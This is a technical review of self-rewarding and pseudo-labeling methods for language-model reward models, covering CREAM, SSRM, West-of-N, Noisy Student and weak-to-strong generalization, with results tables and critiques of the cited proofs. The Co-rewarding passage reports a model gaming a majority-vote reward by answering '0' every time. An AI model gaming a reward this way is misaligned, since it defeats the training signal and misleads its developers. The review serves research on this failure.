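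The table gives the average accuracy of a Llama 3 model on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

| Training stage | Plain self-rewarding (%) | CREAM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and then lost more than 12 points. A test that stopped after two rounds, like the one by Yuan and colleagues, would have missed nearly all of that decline. CREAM peaked after three rounds and lost about one point afterward.

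Softening limits how confident a model becomes in a wrong label, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. After two rounds of CREAM, the consistency rate between successive versions was 0.92, while their accuracy at ranking answers was no higher than 70 percent. In the quality-and-length example, two versions with the same length bonus would agree on every pair, so C would be 1 and the method would not soften the labels.

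Llama 2, a weaker model, gained much more from outside information than from its own labels. Its accuracy began at 49.4 percent. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding reduced this to 40.1 percent, and two rounds of CREAM raised it to 50.5 percent. When a separate reward model supplied the labels, with help from the benchmarks' training answers, accuracy reached 59.4 percent. For Llama 3, however, CREAM did slightly better than the separate reward model, 83.4 to 82.1 percent.

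Later methods also compare versions. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains an evaluator on its own preference labels and stores each example's labels from earlier rounds. It combines them with the current votes, which reduces the influence of one unusual round, but an error that appears in every round passes this check too.

### The case for repeating the loop

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical case that repetition makes self-rewarding more reliable. It studies a policy whose reward for an answer is the log-probability the policy itself assigns to that answer. In each round, the policy writes pairs of answers, and a form of DPO trains it toward the answers to which it already assigns higher probability.

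Their analysis depends on a quantity called the policy condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*|x)

Here y* is the policy's most likely answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 1 percent on every prompt, κ is 100. Long answers make κ very large. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 90 percent, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

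Fu and colleagues first show that a single round can fail. They count a failure when the trained policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. For any algorithm that trains once on n samples, there is a hard case in which the share of prompts that fail is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the initial condition number and |Π| is the number of candidate models. A policy that starts with its probability spread thinly therefore needs a great many samples. The threshold of one half matters because greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, is certain to find the most likely answer only when that answer has more than half the probability.

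With T rounds, the share of prompts on which the most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is bounded, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The constant c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the next most likely one. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, and they present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

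The definition of c weakens the claim about poor starts. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the initial policy, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that remains. If the initial policy spreads its probability very thinly, c is small and the bound stays large however many rounds follow.

A more basic limit is that the theorem counts a policy as successful even if it gives 99 percent probability to a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem explains how a policy can become stable and decisive, but it does not rule out a bias that the most likely answers already share.

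When the reward is the policy's own log-probability and the KL penalty has strength β, the best next policy raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to one. This never changes the order of the answers. Suppose β = 1 and a policy gives 40 percent to a wrong answer, 35 percent to the right one and 25 percent to another wrong one. After four rounds, the first wrong answer has 89 percent and the right one has 11 percent. If the answer that started at 40 percent had been right, the policy would have ended up right 89 percent of the time.

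Majority voting can also reinforce a model's own errors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the majority drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

### When confidence tracks quality

Self-rewarding can help if the answers a model considers most likely also tend to be good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe how this can improve a model without new information. A model may give a good answer a higher probability than other answers and still seldom produce it. Training can make the model produce such answers more often, a process they call sharpening.

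Greedy decoding can miss a model's most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent of the time. After A it splits evenly between two continuations, and after B it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a total probability of 30 percent, although the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40 percent. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can be computationally intractable. Sharpening does that search during training, so the model needs less of it later.

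Huang and colleagues also find that the number of samples needed for sharpening grows with the quantity that Fu and colleagues later called the condition number. A model has to produce its best answer occasionally before it can learn to produce it often. Huang and colleagues state that their framework assumes the most likely answer is a useful one.

Their experiments support that assumption for some tasks. They had models write 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

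In the majority-vote experiments described earlier, this relationship depended on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues found that plain voting improved Qwen2.5-7B on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 43.1 to 52.7 percent on one set of competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 50.7 to 62.3 percent on MATH500, but it fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where a moderate starting accuracy did not prevent collapse.

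*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and a reward for the model's own certainty. Training remained stable only when a model specialized in mathematics was trained on mathematics problems with majority voting. Rewarding certainty made the same model collapse after about 200 steps. Problem difficulty partly explains these failures. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong for a much larger share of questions on harder benchmarks.

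Confidence can also stop indicating quality during training. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. In one example, the model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement. Agreement indicated correctness while the model's answers were attempts to solve the problems, but it stopped doing so once training rewarded agreement.

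*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that the harm from training on majority-vote labels depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors push the model's weights in the same direction. Unrelated mistakes on different questions largely cancel out when training combines them in one update. Training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority votes, which mainly made the model's single answers match what its majority would have chosen. Errors caused by a preference for length are unlikely to cancel out, since they favor longer answers on every prompt.

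Several newer methods are meant to detect a wrong majority early. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes, and others that discard or down-weight uncertain labels. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

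## Training only on confident labels

A common defense against confirmation bias is to train only on the teacher's most confident pseudo-labels. A reward model labels a pool of pairs, and the developer excludes from the training set every pair whose confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 80 percent confidence corresponds to a score difference of log 4, or about 1.39.

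### What a confidence threshold assumes

A teacher is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right on 80 percent of the pairs it labels with 80 percent confidence. If the teacher is calibrated, keeping only labels with confidence of at least t should leave at most a fraction 1 − t of them wrong. The filter can still help with an uncalibrated teacher if accuracy rises with confidence. Either condition has to hold on the pairs the teacher labels, which may differ from the pairs it was tested on.

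The quality-and-length example shows how much this matters. The evaluator there scores the difference between two answers as q + 0.5l, where q is the true difference in quality and l the difference in length. Among pairs with a given score difference S, the true difference in quality follows a normal distribution with

mean = S · s_q² / (s_q² + 0.25 s_l²)

variance = 0.25 · s_q² · s_l² / (s_q² + 0.25 s_l²)

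The label is wrong when q and S have opposite signs. When S = 2, the evaluator treats the label as 88 percent certain. If both spreads equal 1, q given this S has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the chance of a wrong label is about 0.02 percent. If the policy then shifts to answers that vary half as much in quality and twice as much in length, the mean falls to 0.4 while the standard deviation stays the same, and the chance of a wrong label rises to about 19 percent.

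This change does not alter the distribution of the evaluator's scores. Their variance, s_q² + 0.25 s_l², is 1.25 both before and after the shift, so a confidence threshold of 80 percent keeps the same share of pairs, a little over a fifth. But the error rate among the kept labels rises from 0.15 percent to 20 percent, and a developer who looked only at the distribution of confidence could not detect the increase.

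Filtering still helps after the shift, because 35 percent of the unfiltered labels would be wrong. But it also makes the training set more one-sided, leaving the student almost no examples in which the shorter answer is preferred. The longer answer is better in half of the shifted pairs, but the evaluator picks it in 85 percent of them, and in more than 99 percent of the pairs it labels confidently.

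### Semi-supervised reward modeling

Semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM), by He and colleagues, is the simplest use of a confidence threshold on preference data. In each of three rounds, a reward model labels data for its successor, and only pairs labeled with at least 80 percent confidence are kept. Each round starts again from the same chat model and relabels the whole pool, so a later round can drop a wrong label if the new model disagrees with it or is unsure.

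He et al. justify the threshold by noting that a model trained on all of its own labels would end up identical to the one that produced them. Keeping only the confident pairs changes the mix of examples, and the student may learn a rule from the clear cases that also settles some of the unclear ones.

Llama3-8B started with a sixteenth of the labels and scored 84.2 percent on RewardBench after three rounds of self-labeling. The same model trained on a quarter of the original labels and no pseudo-labels scored 83.7 percent. Self-labeling therefore raised this model's score about as much as quadrupling the labeled data did.

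The threshold stayed at 80 percent, but the number of pseudo-labels that passed it grew from about 51,000 in the first round to 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third. Training on hard labels raises a model's confidence whether or not the labels are right, so this growth is not evidence of accuracy. He et al. checked calibration for a smaller model, Gemma-2B. It was underconfident before self-training, and after three rounds its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, so the extra confidence was justified, at least on average.

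Averages can hide a group of pairs that the model consistently gets wrong. RewardBench has separate categories for ordinary chat questions (Chat) and trickier ones (Chat Hard), and Gemma-2B's accuracy rose on one and fell on the other.

| Training stage | Gemma-2B, Chat | Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | Llama3-8B, Chat | Llama3-8B, Chat Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 53.3 |
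| Part of the original labels | 90.8 | 36.0 | 96.1 | 40.8 |
| SSRM, round 1 | 95.3 | 37.1 | 97.8 | 52.9 |
| SSRM, round 2 | 94.4 | 37.1 | 96.7 | 64.0 |
| SSRM, round 3 | 94.4 | 35.7 | 98.3 | 59.2 |
| All original labels | 95.0 | 37.5 | 98.6 | 65.4 |

Gemma-2B scored 36 percent on the hard questions, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had learned something that pointed to the wrong answer on most of them. He et al. attribute this to the opposite length biases of the two categories, saying a small model lacks the capacity to fit both.

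The table partly supports them. Gemma-2B's drop came from the original labels, before any self-training, and the model trained on all the labels did little better. So pseudo-labeling did not cause the error here. PairRM, by contrast, had no labeled data in the loop and lost accuracy on Chat Hard during self-training. Llama3-8B had a drop similar to Gemma-2B's and then recovered, which fits the idea that a larger model can learn a finer rule from the same data. But He and colleagues did not hold length fixed while varying quality, so length remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested on these models.

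In either case, the threshold did not correct Gemma-2B's error. After three rounds of training on confident labels, its Chat Hard score was still where it had been after training on the original labels, while its overall average had risen from 52.4 to 62.5 percent. Self-training the reward model also improved the policy. When He and colleagues used Gemma-2B reward models to label data for DPO, the policy scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench with labels from the self-trained model, compared with 1.76 with labels from the model before self-training.

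### Looser thresholds and a convergence proof

A strict threshold discards much of the pool, and the discarded pairs are the ones the student most needs to learn. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the selection rule during training. The reward model starts from 15 percent of the original labels and gives each answer a probability of being good. At first, the method keeps a pair if one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once this rule stops being useful, it keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good.

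Huang and colleagues present the second rule as the harder task, but the first rule accepts pairs whose probabilities are closer together. Probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 pass it, a gap of only 0.12. If the probabilities come from applying the sigmoid to Bradley–Terry scores, a pair at the cutoff has a confidence of about 60 percent, well below the 80 percent that SSRM requires. Huang and colleagues also tried cutoffs as strict as 0.75 and 0.25, but in every case the loosest option they tested gave the most consistent improvement, so keeping more pairs evidently mattered more on their data than keeping only the cleanest labels.

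With Llama 3 8B on a dataset of helpful dialogue, accuracy rose from 56.9 to 68.6 percent, against 70.5 percent with all the labels. Mistral 7B reached 68.1 percent, against 68.0 percent with all the labels. The first round brought the largest gain, 4.5 points on average over three datasets. The second brought the smallest, and it made Llama 2 13B worse on one dataset. Huang and colleagues explain that by then the model had little left to learn from easy pairs. Accuracy improved again when they switched to the other rule in the third round.

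The paper also includes a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, assuming that the starting model beats guessing and that its confident labels are right more than half the time. Those assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion. For example, a reward model could be right on 70 percent of pairs and keep a set of labels that are 55 percent right. This meets both assumptions, but a student that reproduced those labels would be right only 55 percent of the time on similar pairs. The proof relies on the unsupported claim that training on mostly correct labels improves the model, and the paper's own results include a counterexample, since Llama 2 13B declined in the second round.

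### Comparing the best answer with the worst

Another way to get confident labels is to choose answers that are easy to tell apart. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the policy and paired the best with the worst, as judged by a preference model trained on human comparisons. They used a knockout tournament to find the best and worst answers because their preference model compares two answers at a time. The name combines "worst" with "best-of-N", which means sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

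Pace and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with an 11-billion-parameter model. They trained the base reward model on half of the human comparisons and used the prompts from the other half for the new pairs. The table shows accuracy on held-out human comparisons and how often the reward model's top choice among 64 summaries beat a single ordinary summary, according to a separate judge trained on the held-out human data.

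| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy (%) | Win rate of the top choice (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two ordinary answers | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best of 64 and a random answer | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Pseudo-labeling ordinary pairs slightly lowered accuracy, but pseudo-labeling extreme pairs helped about as much as, or more than, having people label the other half of the data. Pace and colleagues say extreme pairs helped because they have fewer wrong labels and because all the new answers come from the current policy, whereas the human comparisons cover answers that this policy would seldom write. The second reason can't explain the gain by itself, because the ordinary pairs also came from the current policy. Discarding the least confident of the extreme pairs improved the results further.

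The gains were larger when the base reward model was more accurate. This is a familiar limit of self-training, which improves weak models less than strong ones.

### The guarantee for extreme pairs

Pace and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the label on a best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Here ε is the largest error that the preference model makes on any pair. Write P*(pair) for the true probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, and P(pair) for the model's estimate, so that the two never differ by more than ε. The method picks the pair with the highest estimate. For the chosen pair and any other pair that the policy could produce,

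P*(chosen) ≥ P(chosen) − ε ≥ P(other) − ε ≥ P*(other) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the chosen pair has the highest estimate. If people would all agree on some pair the policy can produce, P*(other) can be 1, and the result follows. With ε = 0.1, at least 80 percent of the labels are correct.

The last line of the proof assumes that people would agree unanimously on at least one pair, but this assumption is missing from the theorem's statement. Without it, the guarantee is the clearest available preference minus 2ε. If people would split 90 to 10 on the clearest pair and ε is 0.1, the guarantee is only 70 percent. The assumption is reasonable for a weak policy, since 64 attempts at a summary will probably include a good one and a garbled one. A strong policy may write 64 answers of similar quality, so the guarantee can weaken as the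 policy improves.

The bound on the error is a much stronger requirement. Tests of reward models measure an average error over some set of pairs, whereas ε is the maximum over every pair the policy could write. If the model prefers the wrong answer in even one pair where people would be unanimous, its estimate for the correct order is below 0.5, so ε is above 0.5 and the guarantee falls below zero. The preference model that Pace and colleagues used on summaries agreed with held-out human labels 72.5 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human labels, but very likely at least some of it concerned clear-cut pairs.

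### Why errors gather at the top of the scores

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore also selects for overrated answers, which may be far more common among the very highest scores than in the pool as a whole.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an invented citation that makes it worse than any answer without one, but the reward model scores it above them all and ranks the rest perfectly. The reward model labels 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly. But among 64 answers, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one has an invented citation, which the reward model then labels as the better answer in the pair. Among 1,000 answers, the chance is 63 percent. As the number of answers grows, the share of wrong labels approaches 100 percent, even though the reward model is fully confident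 in each label.

Selection can also make labels more accurate. In the quality-and-length example after the policy's shift, 35 percent of ordinary pairs have the wrong label, but only about 5 percent of best-against-worst pairs from 64 answers do, and the rate keeps falling as N grows. Very long answers and very good answers are equally rare there, so a top score always requires some of both. Selection backfires when extreme overrating is more common than extreme quality. Even in this example, where selection helps, the longer answer wins nearly every selected pair, so the student has little chance to learn to distinguish length from quality.

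Reward over-optimization is the general name for this effect. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they selected or trained answers ever harder against a smaller reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

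KL again measures the distance from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. For N = 64, d is about 1.8, which can be before or after the peak depending on the reward model, so no value of N is safe in general.

Pace and colleagues looked for such a downturn and found none up to N = 64. Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, kept rising with N and eventually exceeded that of the most confident human comparisons. When they repeated the procedure with answers from a policy already trained against the reward model, the new reward model gained less accuracy on human comparisons, but its top choices improved further. These results are encouraging for moderate selection, although the judge in such tests is also a model and may share some of the reward model's biases.

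### False positives in larger samples

A newer argument concerns the prompts that enter the training set only when N is large. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied mathematics problems with an automatic checker that compares final answers. A solution with faulty reasoning can pass by luck. Let ε now be the chance that an incorrect solution passes. If a problem yields one passing solution in N attempts, so that its overall pass rate is 1/N, the share of its passing solutions that are false positives works out to

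ε(N − 1)/(1 − ε)

With ε = 5 percent, this is 5 percent of the passing solutions at N = 2, 37 percent at N = 8 and 79 percent at N = 16. The checker is equally reliable throughout, but on harder problems fewer of the passing solutions are correct.

Human experts who reread solutions that had passed the checker found the same trend. They judged 28 percent to be false positives when it took two attempts to find a passing solution, 35 percent when it took three or four, and 49 percent when it took five to eight. Two language models that reread such solutions flagged far fewer, with the stricter one flagging 24 percent in the five-to-eight-attempt group.

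Rao and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0". The policy produced a solution matching the false answer on 4.3 percent of the corrupted problems with two attempts per problem, and on 28.1 percent with 16.

Sample size had a less clear effect on the trained policy than on the labels. With the corrupted answers, accuracy after four rounds was 19.1 percent when sampling 16 solutions and 12.7 percent when sampling two, because two attempts yielded only a quarter as many training pairs. With the correct answers, larger samples slightly hurt a Llama model (20.7 percent with 16 solutions and 21.7 percent with two) and slightly helped Qwen3-4B (57.8 percent with 16 and 56.7 percent with two). Larger samples bring in more false positives, but the additional correct pairs can outweigh them.

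The formula does not apply directly to West-of-N because a reward model has no fixed pass mark, but the same reasoning applies to any prompt where good answers are rare. When a high score appears only after many attempts, it is more likely to result from luck or overrating. Filtering by confidence can't correct for this because it uses only the score.

### Calibrating on human labels

Confidence is a poor basis for selection if pseudo-labels have already distorted it. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion in reward models for generated music in *CMI-RewardBench*. They had an audio-capable language model compare about 130,000 pairs of clips in both orders, and kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which its judgment was the same each time. They then trained a reward model on these labels and tested it on human labels.

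The model's accuracy was about 71 percent, but its average loss on the human labels (−log of the probability given to the correct choice) could exceed 1.2. Giving each choice a 50 percent probability would produce a loss of 0.69. A model with 71 percent accuracy that always reported 71 percent confidence would have a loss of 0.60. To reach 1.2 at the same accuracy with constant confidence, it would have to report about 98 percent confidence on every pair. A confidence threshold of 80 percent would then keep every pair.

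Meanwhile, the loss on held-out pseudo-labels stayed stable, so a developer without human labels would not have noticed the problem. Ma and colleagues reduced it with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 so that training no longer rewards confidence above 90 percent. After further training on human labels, accuracy on musical quality was 77.8 percent with smoothing, 75.2 percent without it and 75.0 percent with no pseudo-labels at all. Nearly all the benefit of the pseudo-labels depended on limiting the model's confidence, though the smoothed model also trained on them for a shorter time.

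Other developers add more filters to the model's own output. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a rationale before it gives a preference. In each of three rounds, the model labeled half a million new pairs. The team took a majority vote over several runs, dropped labels below a confidence threshold, and had a second model write a rationale for each remaining label. Rule-based checks then removed rationales that were too long, malformed or inconsistent with the label.

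The vote removes labels that vary from run to run, and the threshold removes low-confidence ones, but neither removes errors that the model makes consistently and confidently. The rationales don't help either, because the second model is given the label and asked to justify it. The student therefore trains on wrong labels along with arguments for them. GRAM-R² still scored 10.1 points higher on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, than a conventional reward model built on the same Llama model. That gain also reflects a million labeled pairs and the rationales, so it does not show how well the filters worked.

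Human labels can instead determine what counts as confident. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that learn the tastes of individual users. Each user supplies a few dozen comparisons, and a large pool of single answers has no labels. After every pass through the data, the method uses only a user's own comparisons to fit a curve that converts an answer's score into the chance that the user would choose it. The curve never falls as the score rises. Only answers with a very high or very low chance of being chosen receive pseudo-labels.

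Pseudo-labels can still change the scores, but they can't change the human choices used to fit the curve that converts those scores into confidence. This removes one way a model's confidence could reinforce itself. However, the model has already trained on the comparisons used to fit the curve, so it probably separates those answers better than new ones, which would make the curve too optimistic.

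The method also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which preference training does not provide. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any single cutoff would misjudge at least one answer. Xu and colleagues therefore penalize the model when the average score of a labeled pair moves away from zero. For users in the training data, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without this penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. Both versions were calibrated on human labels, so calibration alone was not enough.

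Xu and colleagues also tested pseudo-labeling when the unlabeled answers came from different language models than the labeled ones. They flipped a fifth of the labels at random to leave room for improvement. Pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when both sets of answers came from the same models, 2.1 points when half of the unlabeled answers came from other models, and 0.7 points when all of them did. A policy's answers move away from the labeled data in a similar way during training, so a curve fitted to human choices about its early answers would need new human choices to stay accurate.

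## When a student corrects its teacher

A confidence filter discards doubtful labels but can't correct the wrong labels it keeps. A student model can sometimes become more accurate than the labels it learned from, because the rule it learns predicts different labels for some examples. This has worked well for photographs, but whether it works for preference pairs depends on what caused the wrong labels.

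### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a teacher on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They screened 300 million more photographs with a small model, filtered them by confidence and balanced the classes, which left 81 million. The teacher labeled these, and a student at least as large trained on them and the original labeled images. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

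The teacher labeled clean photographs, and the student was trained to predict those labels from distorted versions. Training also switched off random units in the student (dropout) and skipped random layers. The pseudo-labels were the teacher's probabilities, so without this noise, a student identical to the teacher would already match them perfectly and training would not change it.

The table compares the largest network, EfficientNet-L2, with and without this training. The last three tests use unusually difficult, corrupted or slightly altered photographs.

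| Test | Labeled images only | Noisy Student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-C corruption error (lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P flip rate (lower is better) | 23.7 | 12.2 |

Xie and colleagues tested the role of noise on a smaller network, EfficientNet-B5, by removing it from the student's training on unlabeled images.

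| Training | Accuracy with 1.3 million unlabeled images (%) | Accuracy with 130 million (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled images only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Noisy Student | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Without image distortion | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Without any noise | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| With noise in the teacher too | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Without noise, pseudo-labels added 0.3 points in the larger experiment and nothing in the smaller one. Noise therefore accounted for most of the benefit. It helped only when applied to the student, because adding it to the teacher produced worse labels.

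Noisy Student's accuracy also rose over three rounds, from 87.6 to 88.1 and then 88.4 percent, although the last round used a larger share of unlabeled images. In the CREAM experiments, by contrast, language models trained with plain self-rewarding peaked after one round. One difference is that every Noisy Student round included the original labeled images.

### How neighbors outvote a wrong label

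Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* how training a student on a teacher's labels can remove errors. They call two examples neighbors if small changes to each can make them the same or nearly the same. A student is consistent if small changes to an example don't alter the student's answer.

Suppose five photographs of dogs are all neighbors, and the teacher labels four of them "dog" and one "cat". A consistent student has to give all five the same label. "Dog" contradicts one pseudo-label and "cat" contradicts four, so the student that fits the pseudo-labels best chooses "dog" and corrects the teacher's mistake. If the teacher had labeled four of the five "cat", the same process would have spread the error to the fifth.

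The theory needs wrongly labeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Its condition, called expansion, applies to every sufficiently small set V of examples in a class:

P(neighborhood of V) ≥ c · P(V)

Here P is the share of the class that a set contains, and the right side can't exceed 1. In the example, the mislabeled photograph has a neighborhood of five photographs, including itself, so c is 5. The other c − 1 have correct labels.

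A further condition, separation, requires that small changes rarely alter the true class. Let μ be the share of examples for which they can. Wei and colleagues prove that if the teacher errs on less than a third of every class and c is greater than 3, the best student satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The bound has a factor of 2 because the student can repeat some of the teacher's wrong labels and also make new mistakes on examples the teacher labeled correctly. Each group of mistakes can be up to 1/(c − 1) times the teacher's error. If c = 5 and the teacher is wrong on 20 percent of each class, the student's error is at most 10 percent plus 2.5μ. At c = 3, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

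The neighbors don't have to be in the training set. Wei and colleagues used an image generator to look for correctly classified neighbors of misclassified images. The neighbors they found by searching all the images it could produce were much closer than any in a sample of 100,000 of those images. A network that treats similar images alike can benefit from such neighbors without seeing them. But the theorem describes the student that best balances fitting the labels against staying consistent, and ordinary training may not find that student.

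### Errors that the student cannot easily learn

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies teachers that leave some examples unlabeled, as a confidence filter does. It distinguishes pseudo-label correction, where the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples that had no label.

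In their experiment, a crude rule labeled a movie review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. It gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's numerical representations of each review's meaning. The student figures below are the worst of five runs.

| Error rate (%) | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
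| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule, on reviews it labeled | 11 | 33 |
| Student, on the same reviews | 4 | 35 |
| Student, on reviews the rule left unlabeled | 16 | 29 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It did much better than guessing on both positive and negative unlabeled reviews.

Lang and colleagues relate this difference to expansion. If α is the teacher's error rate in a class and the student is perfectly consistent, their bound is

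student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

In this formula, c measures how well neighbors connect the correctly labeled examples to the wrongly labeled ones. It has a different scale from the c used by Wei and colleagues. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative, and the student's error must be lower than its rate of disagreement with the teacher. The estimated c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. For positive reviews, the bound is 0.29 + 0.33 × 0.25, or about 37 percent, which is above the rule's error rate, so it does not guarantee any correction.

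Correction also depends on what the student can learn. A student that used only word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and learn nothing about reviews that contained neither word. A student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without getting other labels wrong.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this idea exact for regression, where models predict a number:

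student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher after training. The result requires that the student can represent the truth, as well as any blend of two functions it can represent. The student then learns the function closest to the teacher's among those it can represent. Its error, measured as the average squared difference from the truth, is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

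In the quality-and-length example, the evaluator scores a preference pair as q + 0.5l, where the true difference is q. If l has a standard deviation of 1, the evaluator's average squared error is 0.25. A student with no information about length could at best learn q, which would give it a misfit of 0.25 and an error of zero. A student that can measure length would learn q + 0.5l exactly, with a misfit of zero and the evaluator's full error of 0.25. Language models can estimate length easily, so a larger or more capable student has no particular difficulty learning this mistake.

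### Strong reward models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether large language models could outperform the much smaller models that labeled their training data. The small model stood in for human supervisors of a future system more capable than they are. Results of this kind usually come as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

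(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on true labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 70 percent, a student that scores 65 percent has recovered half the gap.

Burns and colleagues tested students on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers. On the same three kinds of task, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent of the gap on language benchmarks but rarely more than 20 percent in reward modeling. In chess, the share fell as students got larger. Burns and colleagues improved their reward models by first training the student to generate the text in the comparison data. This raised the recovered share by about 10 to 20 percent, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

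More recent reward models have recovered more of the gap. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used teachers with 1 to 2 billion parameters to label data for students with 8 billion, across six datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen. The student beat its teacher on held-out pairs from the same dataset in 9 of the 12 combinations and fell below it in the other 3. The Llama students recovered between 32 and 146 percent of the gap, where a share above 100 percent means the student beat the model trained on the dataset's own labels. These percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because the Llama gaps were only about two to five points. Most of the Qwen gaps were under one point.

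Le and colleagues argue that such gains can hide failures on other data. For example, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 4.8 points on one other dataset but by only 1.5 on another. But the plain student still beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers to a different dataset. It scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling on these datasets, though Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall also occurred when the student trained on the original labels.

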